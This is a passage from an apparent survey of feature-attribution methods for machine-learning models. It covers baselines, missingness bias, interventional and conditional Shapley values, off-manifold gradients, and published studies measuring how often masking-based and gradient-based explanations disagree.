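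Methods for language models also vary. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces a missing token's embedding with that of the end-of-text marker. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids start and end markers because they can act as attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention whatever the text contains. It uses padding tokens instead, although in the Qwen models the padding token is also the end marker. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves every token in place and stops the model from attending to those treated as missing, because deleting them would shift the positions of the others.

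*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and argues that it removes a word's meaning without out-of-distribution artefacts. This can be true only if the model has learned what the token means, as some language models do because they are trained to fill in masked positions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for a model whose pretraining a later section describes.

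### Two readings of absence

Behind the choice of a baseline lies a question about what "absent" means. Let $S$ be the set of features that keep their real values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main ways to define the score $v(S)$ when the other features are absent. The *interventional* reading replaces the absent features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the features that remain:

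$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The *conditional* reading averages only over values that are likely given the features that remain:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $X'_{\bar S}$ stands for the replacement values, and $X$ for a random example from the data. A fixed baseline is the interventional reading with only one replacement. The two readings agree if the features are independent, but most real features are not.

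Suppose a lender's model has two yes/no inputs: whether an applicant owns a home ($x_1$) and whether the applicant has buildings insurance ($x_2$). Half of all applicants own a home, half have the insurance, and the two answers match for 90 percent of applicants. The model's score is $f = 10x_1$, which doesn't depend on the insurance. The score is 10 for an applicant who has both.

Under the interventional reading, the analyst removes home ownership by drawing a replacement from all applicants. Half of them own a home, so the expected score is 5. Under the conditional reading, the analyst draws only from applicants with insurance, 90 percent of whom own a home, so the expected score is 9.

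| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect of ownership | 5 | 1 |
| Removal effect of insurance | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of ownership | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley value of insurance | 0 | 2 |

The conditional Shapley value gives 2 points to the insurance column, which the model never uses, because knowing that an applicant has insurance raises the expected score from 5 to 9 when nothing else is known. The 2 points correctly reflect a relationship in the data, but they wrongly suggest that the model's formula uses insurance. The interventional version gets the formula right, but it requires scoring insured applicants who own no home, and they make up only 5 percent of applicants.

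Now let the two answers match for every applicant. Training can no longer distinguish between the functions

$$f_c = 10x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

because $x_1 - x_2$ is zero throughout the data. All of them make the same predictions, whatever the value of $c$. For the applicant with both, the interventional removal effects are $5 + c/2$ for ownership and $-c/2$ for insurance, so they depend entirely on a number that the data did not determine. The conditional reading gives each column a removal effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 2.5 for every value of $c$. It never uses an unrealistic applicant, and for that reason it cannot reveal which column the model relies on.

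An auditor who wants to know what the model computes therefore needs the interventional reading and has to accept scores for unusual inputs. The conditional reading suits someone who wants to know what each answer reveals about the likely score. It is harder to calculate because it requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of remaining ones. Analysts often approximate this with a second model that generates plausible replacements. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, caution that such replacements are often complex to produce and can introduce artefacts.

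### Missingness bias in image classifiers

In 2022, Jain and colleagues studied how strongly trained models react to the replacement and called the resulting distortion *missingness bias*. They compared two image classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a complete grid of pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, which then classified the image using only the remaining tokens.

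For example, when parts of a photograph of a flatworm were blacked out, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. Over the whole set, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that look more like a grid of black squares than like the photographs. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

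ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, which suggests that the masking itself was responsible. But they ranked relevance by a ResNet-50's gradients, which they called a rough heuristic. Stronger evidence comes from varying the masks and the models. Replacing black with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results, as did testing two other convolutional networks. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it.

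To find out what this does to explanations, they ran LIME on each image with eight different baseline colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour. In a fairer comparison, with pixels blacked out for both networks, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when its tokens were dropped.

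Transformers can have this problem too. Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. A masking-based explanation of this model would assign high importance to tissue with no bearing on the diagnosis.

### Measurements on language models

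Sridhar and colleagues also measured missingness bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, on multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced between 0 and 90 percent of the words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". Their measure compares how often the model chooses each answer class before and after masking:

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

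where $p_c$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the model assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs. The measure is zero if the shares stay the same. With four equally common answers, a shift to choosing one of them half the time and splitting the rest evenly gives 0.14.

The shift was harder to train away in text than in images. After fine-tuning in which each word had a 50% chance of being masked, the language model's divergence was 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA. An image classifier for brain scans had a divergence of 0.0007 after the same kind of fine-tuning. Built-in support for missing data also did not guarantee a small shift. XGBoost, a program for tabular data that accepts empty cells, appeared to become more biased on two medical datasets when Sridhar and colleagues used that option.

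But part of such a shift can be legitimate. If 70 percent of patients are healthy and a perfect classifier receives a record with every entry removed, its best answer is always "healthy". This gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$, even though the classifier has done nothing wrong. The measure is therefore hardest to interpret when most of the input is missing.

The same difficulty affects the remedy that Sridhar and colleagues propose, a linear correction of the model's outputs that leaves its weights unchanged. The correction often reduced the measured bias more than retraining did, and they conclude that the bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs. But they fit the correction to make the model's answer on a masked input match its answer on the full one, and a good model's answer ought to change if the mask hides the evidence that determined it.

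*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared two ways of removing a word from the input to models that judge sentiment from speech, video and a transcript. These models use BERT, a language model, to turn each word of the transcript into a vector that also depends on the surrounding words. The first method masked the word's vector after BERT had run, together with the matching sound and video. The second deleted the word from the transcript and ran BERT again. Across 728 comparisons, the two methods' effects agreed moderately for sentiment intensity and weakly for the probability of the predicted class.

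The weak agreement has several possible causes. Masking leaves traces of the missing word in the vectors of neighbouring words, whereas deletion removes those traces but shifts the positions of later words. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it does show that neither number can be treated as the effect of the word without specifying how the word was removed.

Some conclusions hold when the baseline changes. *Jacobian Scopes* scored several attribution methods by how far the prediction fell when their top-ranked tokens were replaced, first with zeros and then with padding tokens. With padding tokens, the methods it proposed came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on the LLaMA and Qwen models their ranking relative to the alternatives did not change. These results are averages over many passages, which can stay stable while individual words'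 scores change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six language models, recommends comparing results only when they were produced with the same kind of replacement.

### Five replacements in radar images of floods

In some fields, every available replacement value has a physical meaning. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) examined one such case, a U-Net network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images by labelling each pixel as water or background. Water usually looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite. Schlegel and Hänsch drew on about 450 labelled images from eleven floods and kept 44 test images after discarding those with heavy cloud in their labels.

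They altered one patch at a time, usually 32 by 32 pixels, and measured how much the average probability of water fell across the area that the network had labelled as water. They left the altered patch itself out of this average. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction elsewhere in the image, and a negative score means that it worked against it. The network and the images stayed the same, and only the replacement changed:

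- The lowest value in the image channel gave mostly positive scores everywhere, and higher ones for background than for water. This value is close to that of water, so masking dry land amounts to adding a dark pool.
- The mean value of background pixels gave scores whose sign depended on the scene. In some images dominated by water, the water patches counted against the prediction of water. In others with wide rivers, they supported it.
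- A constant drawn from the pixels around the patch gave maps similar to those from the background mean, with more local variation.
- A patch from another image also gave similar maps once Schlegel and Hänsch had averaged over several draws. Most of the dataset is background, so most random patches are too.
- Shuffling the pixels inside the patch highlighted the shoreline. It keeps the brightness values and destroys only their arrangement, which matters most where water meets land.

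An analyst could therefore conclude from the same image that the network relies on dry land, water or the boundary between them. The result for patches from other images also qualifies the common recommendation to sample replacements from the data. This isn't neutral in an unbalanced dataset, because most of the patches show the most common class.

Schlegel and Hänsch had grouped the images partly by the scores that the background mean gave to water, so the groups could be expected to differ in sign. The grouping does not explain why the lowest channel value gave mostly positive scores in all the groups. The study covers one network and a small test set, and its numbers may not hold for photographs.

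Schlegel and Hänsch also encountered the problem when evaluating the maps with an erasure test, which removes the top-ranked regions and tracks the loss of accuracy. They first tried to remove regions by adding random noise, but the network labelled the noisy regions as water whatever had been there before. They then replaced water with the average background and background with the average water. This removes water in almost the same way as the background-mean method does, so the test may favour that method's maps.

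### Slopes away from the data

A gradient requires no masked input, but even the immediate surroundings of a real input contain regions that training did not cover. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost all ways of changing them slightly produce something that no camera would record, such as a faint speckle. Researchers often picture realistic inputs as a thin curved sheet, the *data manifold*, inside a much larger space. At any point on the sheet, the gradient splits into a part along it and a part pointing away from it:

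$$\nabla f = P\,\nabla f + (I - P)\,\nabla f$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the directions along the sheet. Training examples show how the correct answer changes along the sheet. They contain no information about the directions that leave it.

The lender's model is a simple example. If ownership and insurance always match, the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The slopes of $f_c$ are $10 + c$ and $-c$. The data determine their sum, 10, which is the rate of change when both answers change together. How the 10 is divided between the two columns depends on $c$, which the data do not determine, and so does any ranking of the columns by slope. With $c = 20$, the slopes are 30 and −20, and the model's predictions are still correct for every applicant.

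Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that even an ideal classifier would not settle the matter. With equally common classes, the ideal probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)}.$$

No class produces an input $x$ that lies off the manifold, so the fraction is 0/0 there. Defining a correct slope at such an input requires first deciding what unrealistic inputs should mean, which is the same kind of decision as choosing a baseline.

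They also tested trained networks. They estimated the manifold of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They added random changes of a fixed size to the images, either along the estimated manifold or at right angles to it, and measured how much the output of a ResNet-18 classifier shifted. With little or no training for robustness, the output shifted more for changes at right angles, which do not match differences between real photographs, than for changes along the manifold, which do.

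This has a direct consequence for gradients. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the share of the output's squared change that comes from leaving the manifold equals

$$\frac{\lVert (I-P)\,\nabla f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2},$$

the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the manifold. In an ordinary network, much of what a gradient map displays can therefore be sensitivity to unrealistic changes. The autoencoder only approximates the manifold, so the experiment supports this qualitatively and does not give a precise share.

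The training procedure can determine slopes away from the data that the examples leave open. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, whose slopes are exactly zero in directions that the data never take. For the lender's model, a very light penalty of this kind selects $c = -5$, the value that minimises $(10 + c)^2 + c^2$, and both slopes become 5. The slopes are now well defined, but they are equal because of the penalty, not because of any evidence about the two columns. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee for deep networks. A later section covers training that penalises their slopes directly.

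Training constrains a model's gradients even less for text, because the embeddings of actual tokens are isolated points. A small enough step from one leads to a vector that represents no token, so no direction of the gradient corresponds to a small change that occurs in training. Integrated Gradients has this problem along its entire path.

Masking-based and gradient-based explanations both depend on model behaviour that ordinary training does not determine. Masking depends on the model's scores for unusual combinations of inputs, and the gradient depends on how the score changes over tiny steps in directions that the data never take. Training on masked inputs can therefore make the masked scores meaningful without constraining the gradients. Sarpong and Commey list deliberate manipulation among the failures that result from such gaps, because someone can make the explanations misleading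 while hardly changing the model's ordinary predictions.

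## How often the methods disagree on trained models

In principle, a slope and a removal effect can differ by any amount. On real models, the measured difference depends partly on how the analyst compares the two lists of scores. The scores are often on different scales, because a gradient is a rate of change and a Shapley value is a share of the prediction score. Subtracting one list from the other means little, so most researchers compare rankings and signs.

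For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies about what they count as disagreement. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Almost all of them (22) nearly always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements between methods. The interviewers recruited participants through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, and participants answered from memory. The 84% therefore suggests that specialists know the problem well, but it doesn't measure the share of predictions affected.

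The participants usually looked at the top five to ten features, and 21 called these the most critical information in an explanation. Many also considered two methods to disagree if they gave a top feature opposite signs (19 participants), ranked the top features differently (18), or reversed the order of two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score (16). All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

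### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of explainer agreement. Let $A$ and $B$ be two attributions of the same prediction, and let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores in $A$, ignoring signs. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that the two attributions have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Three stricter measures also divide by $k$ but count fewer of the shared features. *Rank agreement* counts those with the same rank in both lists, *sign agreement* counts those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* counts those with both the same rank and the same sign.

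The other two measures apply to any set of features that the user chooses. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which for $d$ features without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \bigl(R_A(i) - R_B(i)\bigr)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $R_A(i)$ is the rank of feature $i$ in $A$. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

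Suppose that a masking-based and a gradient-based method give these scores to the words of the film review:

| | dull | plot | superb | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking-based | −2.0 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient-based | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The first method ranks the words superb, dull, acting, plot. The second ranks them superb, acting, dull, plot. The four top-$k$ measures are then:

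| Measure | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Only "dull" and "acting" swap places, so the rank correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$ and the pairwise rank agreement is 5/6, or 0.83. An analyst who looks only at the top word would report perfect agreement. An analyst who looks at the top three would find the same three words in both attributions, but only one of them at the same rank.

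Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. At $k=3$, the example passes on feature agreement, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement and fails on the remaining three. They also tried a softer version of rank agreement, which gives partial credit to a shared feature according to how close its two ranks are:

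$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \,\in\, T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)} \left(1 - \frac{|R_A(i)-R_B(i)|}{k}\right)$$

For the three top words this gives $(1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.78$, which would pass, where strict rank agreement gives 0.33.

The measures also differ in the values expected by chance. Two random rankings of $d$ features have an expected feature agreement of $k/d$, a rank agreement of $1/d$, a pairwise rank agreement of 1/2 and a rank correlation of 0. With seven features and $k=5$, the expected feature agreement is 0.71, just under the 0.75 threshold. Feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 in this case, because two sets of five out of seven features must share at least three.

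### Results on tables, text and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared two masking-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, with four gradient-based ones: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For the methods that use sampling, they increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is a less likely cause of the disagreement between methods.

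Their main tabular dataset describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior offences. The task is to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated a defendant as high or low risk. On a neural network trained for this task, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. With $k=5$, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures, but these two also have the highest chance levels.

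The clearest division on this dataset was among the gradient-based methods. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contributions. Agreement was consistently weaker in all four pairings across the two groups.

Krishna and colleagues found similar patterns, and sometimes stronger disagreement, in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. The methods also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate and that more features allow more possible rankings. Having more features lowers the rank agreement expected by chance, from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20, so lower rank agreement on German Credit need not mean that the methods relate to each other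 differently there. In a further test on four datasets, agreement did not change drastically as the number of features rose from 7 to 128. However, on the largest dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other methods.

The text experiment used an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to sort news items into four topics. The network was right on 91% of the test items. The value of $k$ was 11, about a quarter of the average item's length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, against a chance level of roughly 0.02. The two families did separate to some extent here, with gradient-based methods agreeing more with one another than with masking-based ones, especially at larger $k$. Gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, against a chance level of 0.25. LIME's average rank correlation with the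 other five methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

The pattern reversed on photographs, which Krishna and colleagues classified with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient-based methods hardly agreed with each other, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. But the masking-based methods scored whole regions, taken from hand-labelled outlines of the objects, while the gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. Agreeing on the order of a few regions is much easier than agreeing on the order of many thousands of pixels. They therefore suggest that the size of the units being scored may matter a great deal. They did not compare masking-based methods with gradient-based ones on photographs.

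No single figure summarizes these results. Sarpong and Commey attribute to Krishna and colleagues a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. In the original paper, however, 0.50 is the threshold for non-trivial disagreement. No median could cover every pair of methods on all four datasets, because the comparison between the two families on photographs is missing.

### Comparing one feature across many predictions

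All six measures compare the features within one prediction. An analyst can also check whether two methods give a single feature, such as age, high scores for the same people. Koenen and Wright made both comparisons on the COMPAS data. Within each prediction, they reproduced the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues reported. Across defendants, however, each feature's scores were highly correlated between methods, except for the methods that return plain slopes.

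These results are compatible because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change their correlation. In the earlier investment example, changing the baseline reversed the ranking of the two investments, but it lowered the first investment's score by the same $105,000 for every investor. That investment's scores under the two baselines therefore have a correlation of exactly 1.

Koenen and Wright sort methods into four groups by what they compute:

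| Group | What a score measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | The slope at or near the input | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Fixed-reference | The contribution relative to a built-in baseline, often zero | Gradient times input |
| Reference-based | The contribution relative to a baseline the analyst chooses | Integrated Gradients |
| Shapley-based | The contribution relative to the average prediction | Expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many real examples as baselines |

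They tested these groups on simulated data, where the true effect of each feature is known. Each outcome was the sum of separate effects of 12 features, plus noise. They trained 200 networks for each setting. For each feature, they correlated a method's scores with the true effects across 1,000 test cases.

The prediction-sensitive methods' correlations with the true effects varied widely around zero for continuous features and were often negative for categorical ones. A linear effect has the same slope for everyone, so the slope cannot track a contribution that differs from person to person. Most of the other methods agreed with the true effects, and so with one another, if the analyst standardised continuous features and gave each category its own column of zeros and ones. Without this preparation, methods with a zero baseline did worse. Gradient times input also did poorly on non-linear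 effects.

In one of the simulations, Koenen and Wright added a version of SHAP that treats the model as a black box and masks its inputs. Its results were similar to those of Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based methods, so a masking-based method agreed with several gradient-based ones. The plain gradient did not agree with them, although it belongs to the same family as Integrated Gradients.

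The gradient did much better at identifying which features matter. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features had any effect, and Koenen and Wright checked how many of those 10 appeared among each method's top 10. They report this as an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant. Both sets have 10 members, so the score equals the feature agreement between the explanation and the truth, and random selection would score 0.5 on average. For linear effects, the gradient and SmoothGrad separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly. Methods that measure contributions relative to a single baseline did worse, because a relevant feature scores close to zero when its value is near the baseline.

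Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their evidence supports this for data like theirs, where the features are independent and their effects add up. They did not simulate interactions between features, which methods divide differently even with the same baseline.

### The number of words compared

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied how the choice of $k$ affects agreement on text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs averaged 21 tokens. They compared LIME, Partition SHAP (a faster approximation of Shapley values that masks words in nested groups), the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the last two with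 and without multiplication by the input.

Their measure, *agreement@k*, gives each token a relevance equal to the share of methods that include it in their top $k$. It then averages this relevance over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods with $m$ tokens in common, the relevances add up to $k$ and the number of selected tokens is $2k - m$, so

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k-m} = \frac{1}{2-a},$$

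where $a = m/k$ is the share of top tokens in common. Two methods with nothing in common still score 0.5, so these figures look higher than feature agreement. The formula alone would not change the order of two pairs of methods on a given sentence, because a larger overlap always gives a higher score.

LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially at small $k$. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input agreed least, and the remaining pairs fell in between. The plain gradient therefore agreed more with the two masking-based methods than with gradient times input. Kamp and colleagues note that this contrasts with Krishna and colleagues' finding that gradient-based methods agreed more with one another on text. The two studies differ most directly on the pair of plain gradient and gradient times input, which had a feature agreement of 0.61 on the LSTM but was among the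 pairs that agreed least on DistilBERT.

The studies used different networks, tasks, text lengths and values of $k$. They also differed in how they selected the top words: Kamp and colleagues took the tokens with the highest signed scores, whereas Krishna and colleagues took those with the largest absolute scores. In the film review, the masking-based method gives "dull" a score of −2.0, which ranks second by absolute score but last by signed score. The two attributions share one of their top two words by absolute score and both by signed score. Neither study isolates which of these differences caused the conflicting results.

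Kamp and colleagues found that agreement rose with $k$ for pairs with low or medium agreement, while Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as $k$ grew. Both findings can hold because any measure of overlap must reach its maximum once $k$ includes every word, but a measure that requires identical ranks may not.

To avoid choosing one $k$ for all sentences, Kamp and colleagues counted the peaks in each attribution, which are tokens that score higher than both their neighbours and above the sentence's average. Partition SHAP averaged 4.5 peaks per instance and Integrated Gradients averaged 7.3. Using peaks increased the agreement of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with the other methods, but the gain was small when the fixed $k$ was already sensible. Compared with $k=4$, which is about the number of words human annotators marked per instance, the summed agreement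 scores rose by only 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. For $k$ above 5 there was no improvement.

Comparing only peaks can also miss a disagreement. In the film review, "superb" is the only peak under both methods, so they agree perfectly on peaks, even though "dull" counts against a positive verdict under one method and for it under the other.

### Whether the two families form two camps

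Whether methods use masking or gradients does not reliably predict which ones will agree. It fits the LSTM results, where gradient-based methods were closer to one another than to masking-based methods. On the COMPAS data and in the simulations, a better predictor was whether a method measures a slope or a contribution. That distinction does not explain the DistilBERT results. Gradient times input, LIME and Partition SHAP all measure contributions, but gradient times input agreed less with the other two than the plain gradient did.

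LIME and Shapley methods agreed closely on DistilBERT and on photographs divided into regions, but KernelSHAP agreed little with the other methods on the LSTM. Any statement about how often explanations disagree therefore needs to specify the model, the features, the measure and $k$. The safest generalization is that at least some pairs of methods disagreed substantially, by some measures, on tables, text and images.

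None of these studies tested a large language model. Their text models classified short passages, whereas a language model generating text makes a new prediction for each token, often from a prompt of thousands of tokens. With 2,000 tokens and $k=10$, the chance level of feature agreement is 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the news items. The published percentages therefore don't apply to such models, even if the methods behave the same way.

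### What practitioners do with conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 researchers and data scientists, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses. The 68% figure is not an estimate of how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues chose which cases to show. Their paper describes the selection in two conflicting ways, as cases with high disagreement and as the cases with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

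Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one of the explanations or answer that it depends. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. When asked how they resolve such disagreements in their own work, 86% described ad hoc rules or said they were unsure, and the other 14% proposed using a measure such as fidelity to the model.

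## Whether disagreement shows that an explanation is wrong

Suppose LIME ranks "superb" first in a film review and the gradient ranks "acting" first. Both rank the words by how much they mattered to the same prediction, but their disagreement shows that one is wrong only if "mattered" means the same thing in both rankings. The gradient ranks words by slope and LIME ranks them by contribution, so the rankings can differ without contradicting each other, just as a list of countries by population can differ from a list by area.

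### What each method approximates

Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which attribution is correct. In their account, an attribution depends on up to five choices: how to define the score when features are absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and, for methods that pass scores backwards through a network's layers, the quantity that those scores must conserve. Two methods that differ in any of these choices can conflict without either being wrong, but a conflict does show an error when all the choices match. For example, two programs that compute exact Shapley values with the same baseline must return the same numbers, so if they don't, at least one has a bug.

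Han and colleagues describe such differences in a single framework. They treat an explanation as a simple function $g$ that imitates the model $f$ around one input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains the simple functions allowed, here the linear ones. The random change $\xi$ to the input has distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which defines the *neighbourhood* in which $g$ must approximate the model. The loss $\ell$ penalises any mismatch, and the coefficients of the best $g$ are the attribution. Han and colleagues proved that eight methods fit this description and differ only in their neighbourhood and loss. One of them is C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of removing them.

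| Method | Altered inputs | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Scores |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Removal effect | One feature at a time set to zero | Scores |
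| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, with more weight on copies near the original | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Scores |

SmoothGrad can be derived by fitting a linear function to the slopes of $f$ around an input $x_0$. A linear function has the same slopes $w$ everywhere, so the best fit is the $w$ that minimises the average of $\lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w \rVert^2$ over random noise $\xi$. The mean minimises average squared distance, so the best $w$ is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is the definition of SmoothGrad.

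Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because, by definition, every function in $\mathcal{G}$ has an error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ at some point, so the second neighbourhood only has to include that point.

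The fertiliser model $f(x) = x(3-x)$, for inputs between 0 and 2, is an example. The tangent at $x = 2$ is the line $4 - x$, which fits almost perfectly near 2 but gives a yield of 4 without fertiliser, when the true value is 0. The line $g(x) = x$ is exact at 0 and at 2, but it is too low by 1 halfway between them and rises at 2, where the yield is falling. Over the whole range, the line with the smallest maximum error is $x + \tfrac{1}{2}$. It is off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}$, at both ends and in the middle, so $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in absolute error.

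The theorem shows that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model is accurate for every purpose. It doesn't imply that two particular methods will disagree about a particular prediction. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails might also contain only inputs that nobody cares about.

### The question users ask

One could reply that people who read attributions rarely have a neighbourhood in mind. Whichever method they use, they usually want to know what would happen if a feature were changed or removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of cancer trials in which the researchers wanted to know which eligibility rules a trial could drop without changing its result. They took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Madsen and colleagues similarly define input attribution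 as the effect of removing a feature.

Given this reply, a narrower version of the argument still holds. If a user reads two conflicting attributions as answers to the same removal question, with the same baseline, at least one of them is the wrong answer to that question. In the earlier review where either "superb" or "excellent" was enough for the highest score, each word had a Shapley value of 1/2 but a removal effect of 0. A user who read the 1/2 as the effect of removing that word would be wrong, even though it is the correct Shapley value.

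Even under this narrower argument, both answers may be wrong, and the conflict alone doesn't show which one to distrust. A conflict in rankings can also be harmless. If removing either of two words lowers the score by about 0.5, two methods whose estimates are accurate to within 0.01 can rank the words in opposite orders.

### Agreement between methods

Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that their explanations are correct, because both can make the same mistake. For example, with a black baseline, the removal effect and Integrated Gradients both miss a cat's black fur. If a classifier reacts to a mask token, LIME and KernelSHAP can both attribute that reaction to the words the token replaced.

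Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on masked inputs, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that the masks didn't distort the scores. Agreement between the removal effect and gradient times input is stronger evidence, because the gradient doesn't involve a masked input. But both give zero to "superb" and "excellent", and a user who relied on that agreement might wrongly conclude that neither word contributes to the score. Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree, which a later section covers.

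### Limits on what an attribution can reveal

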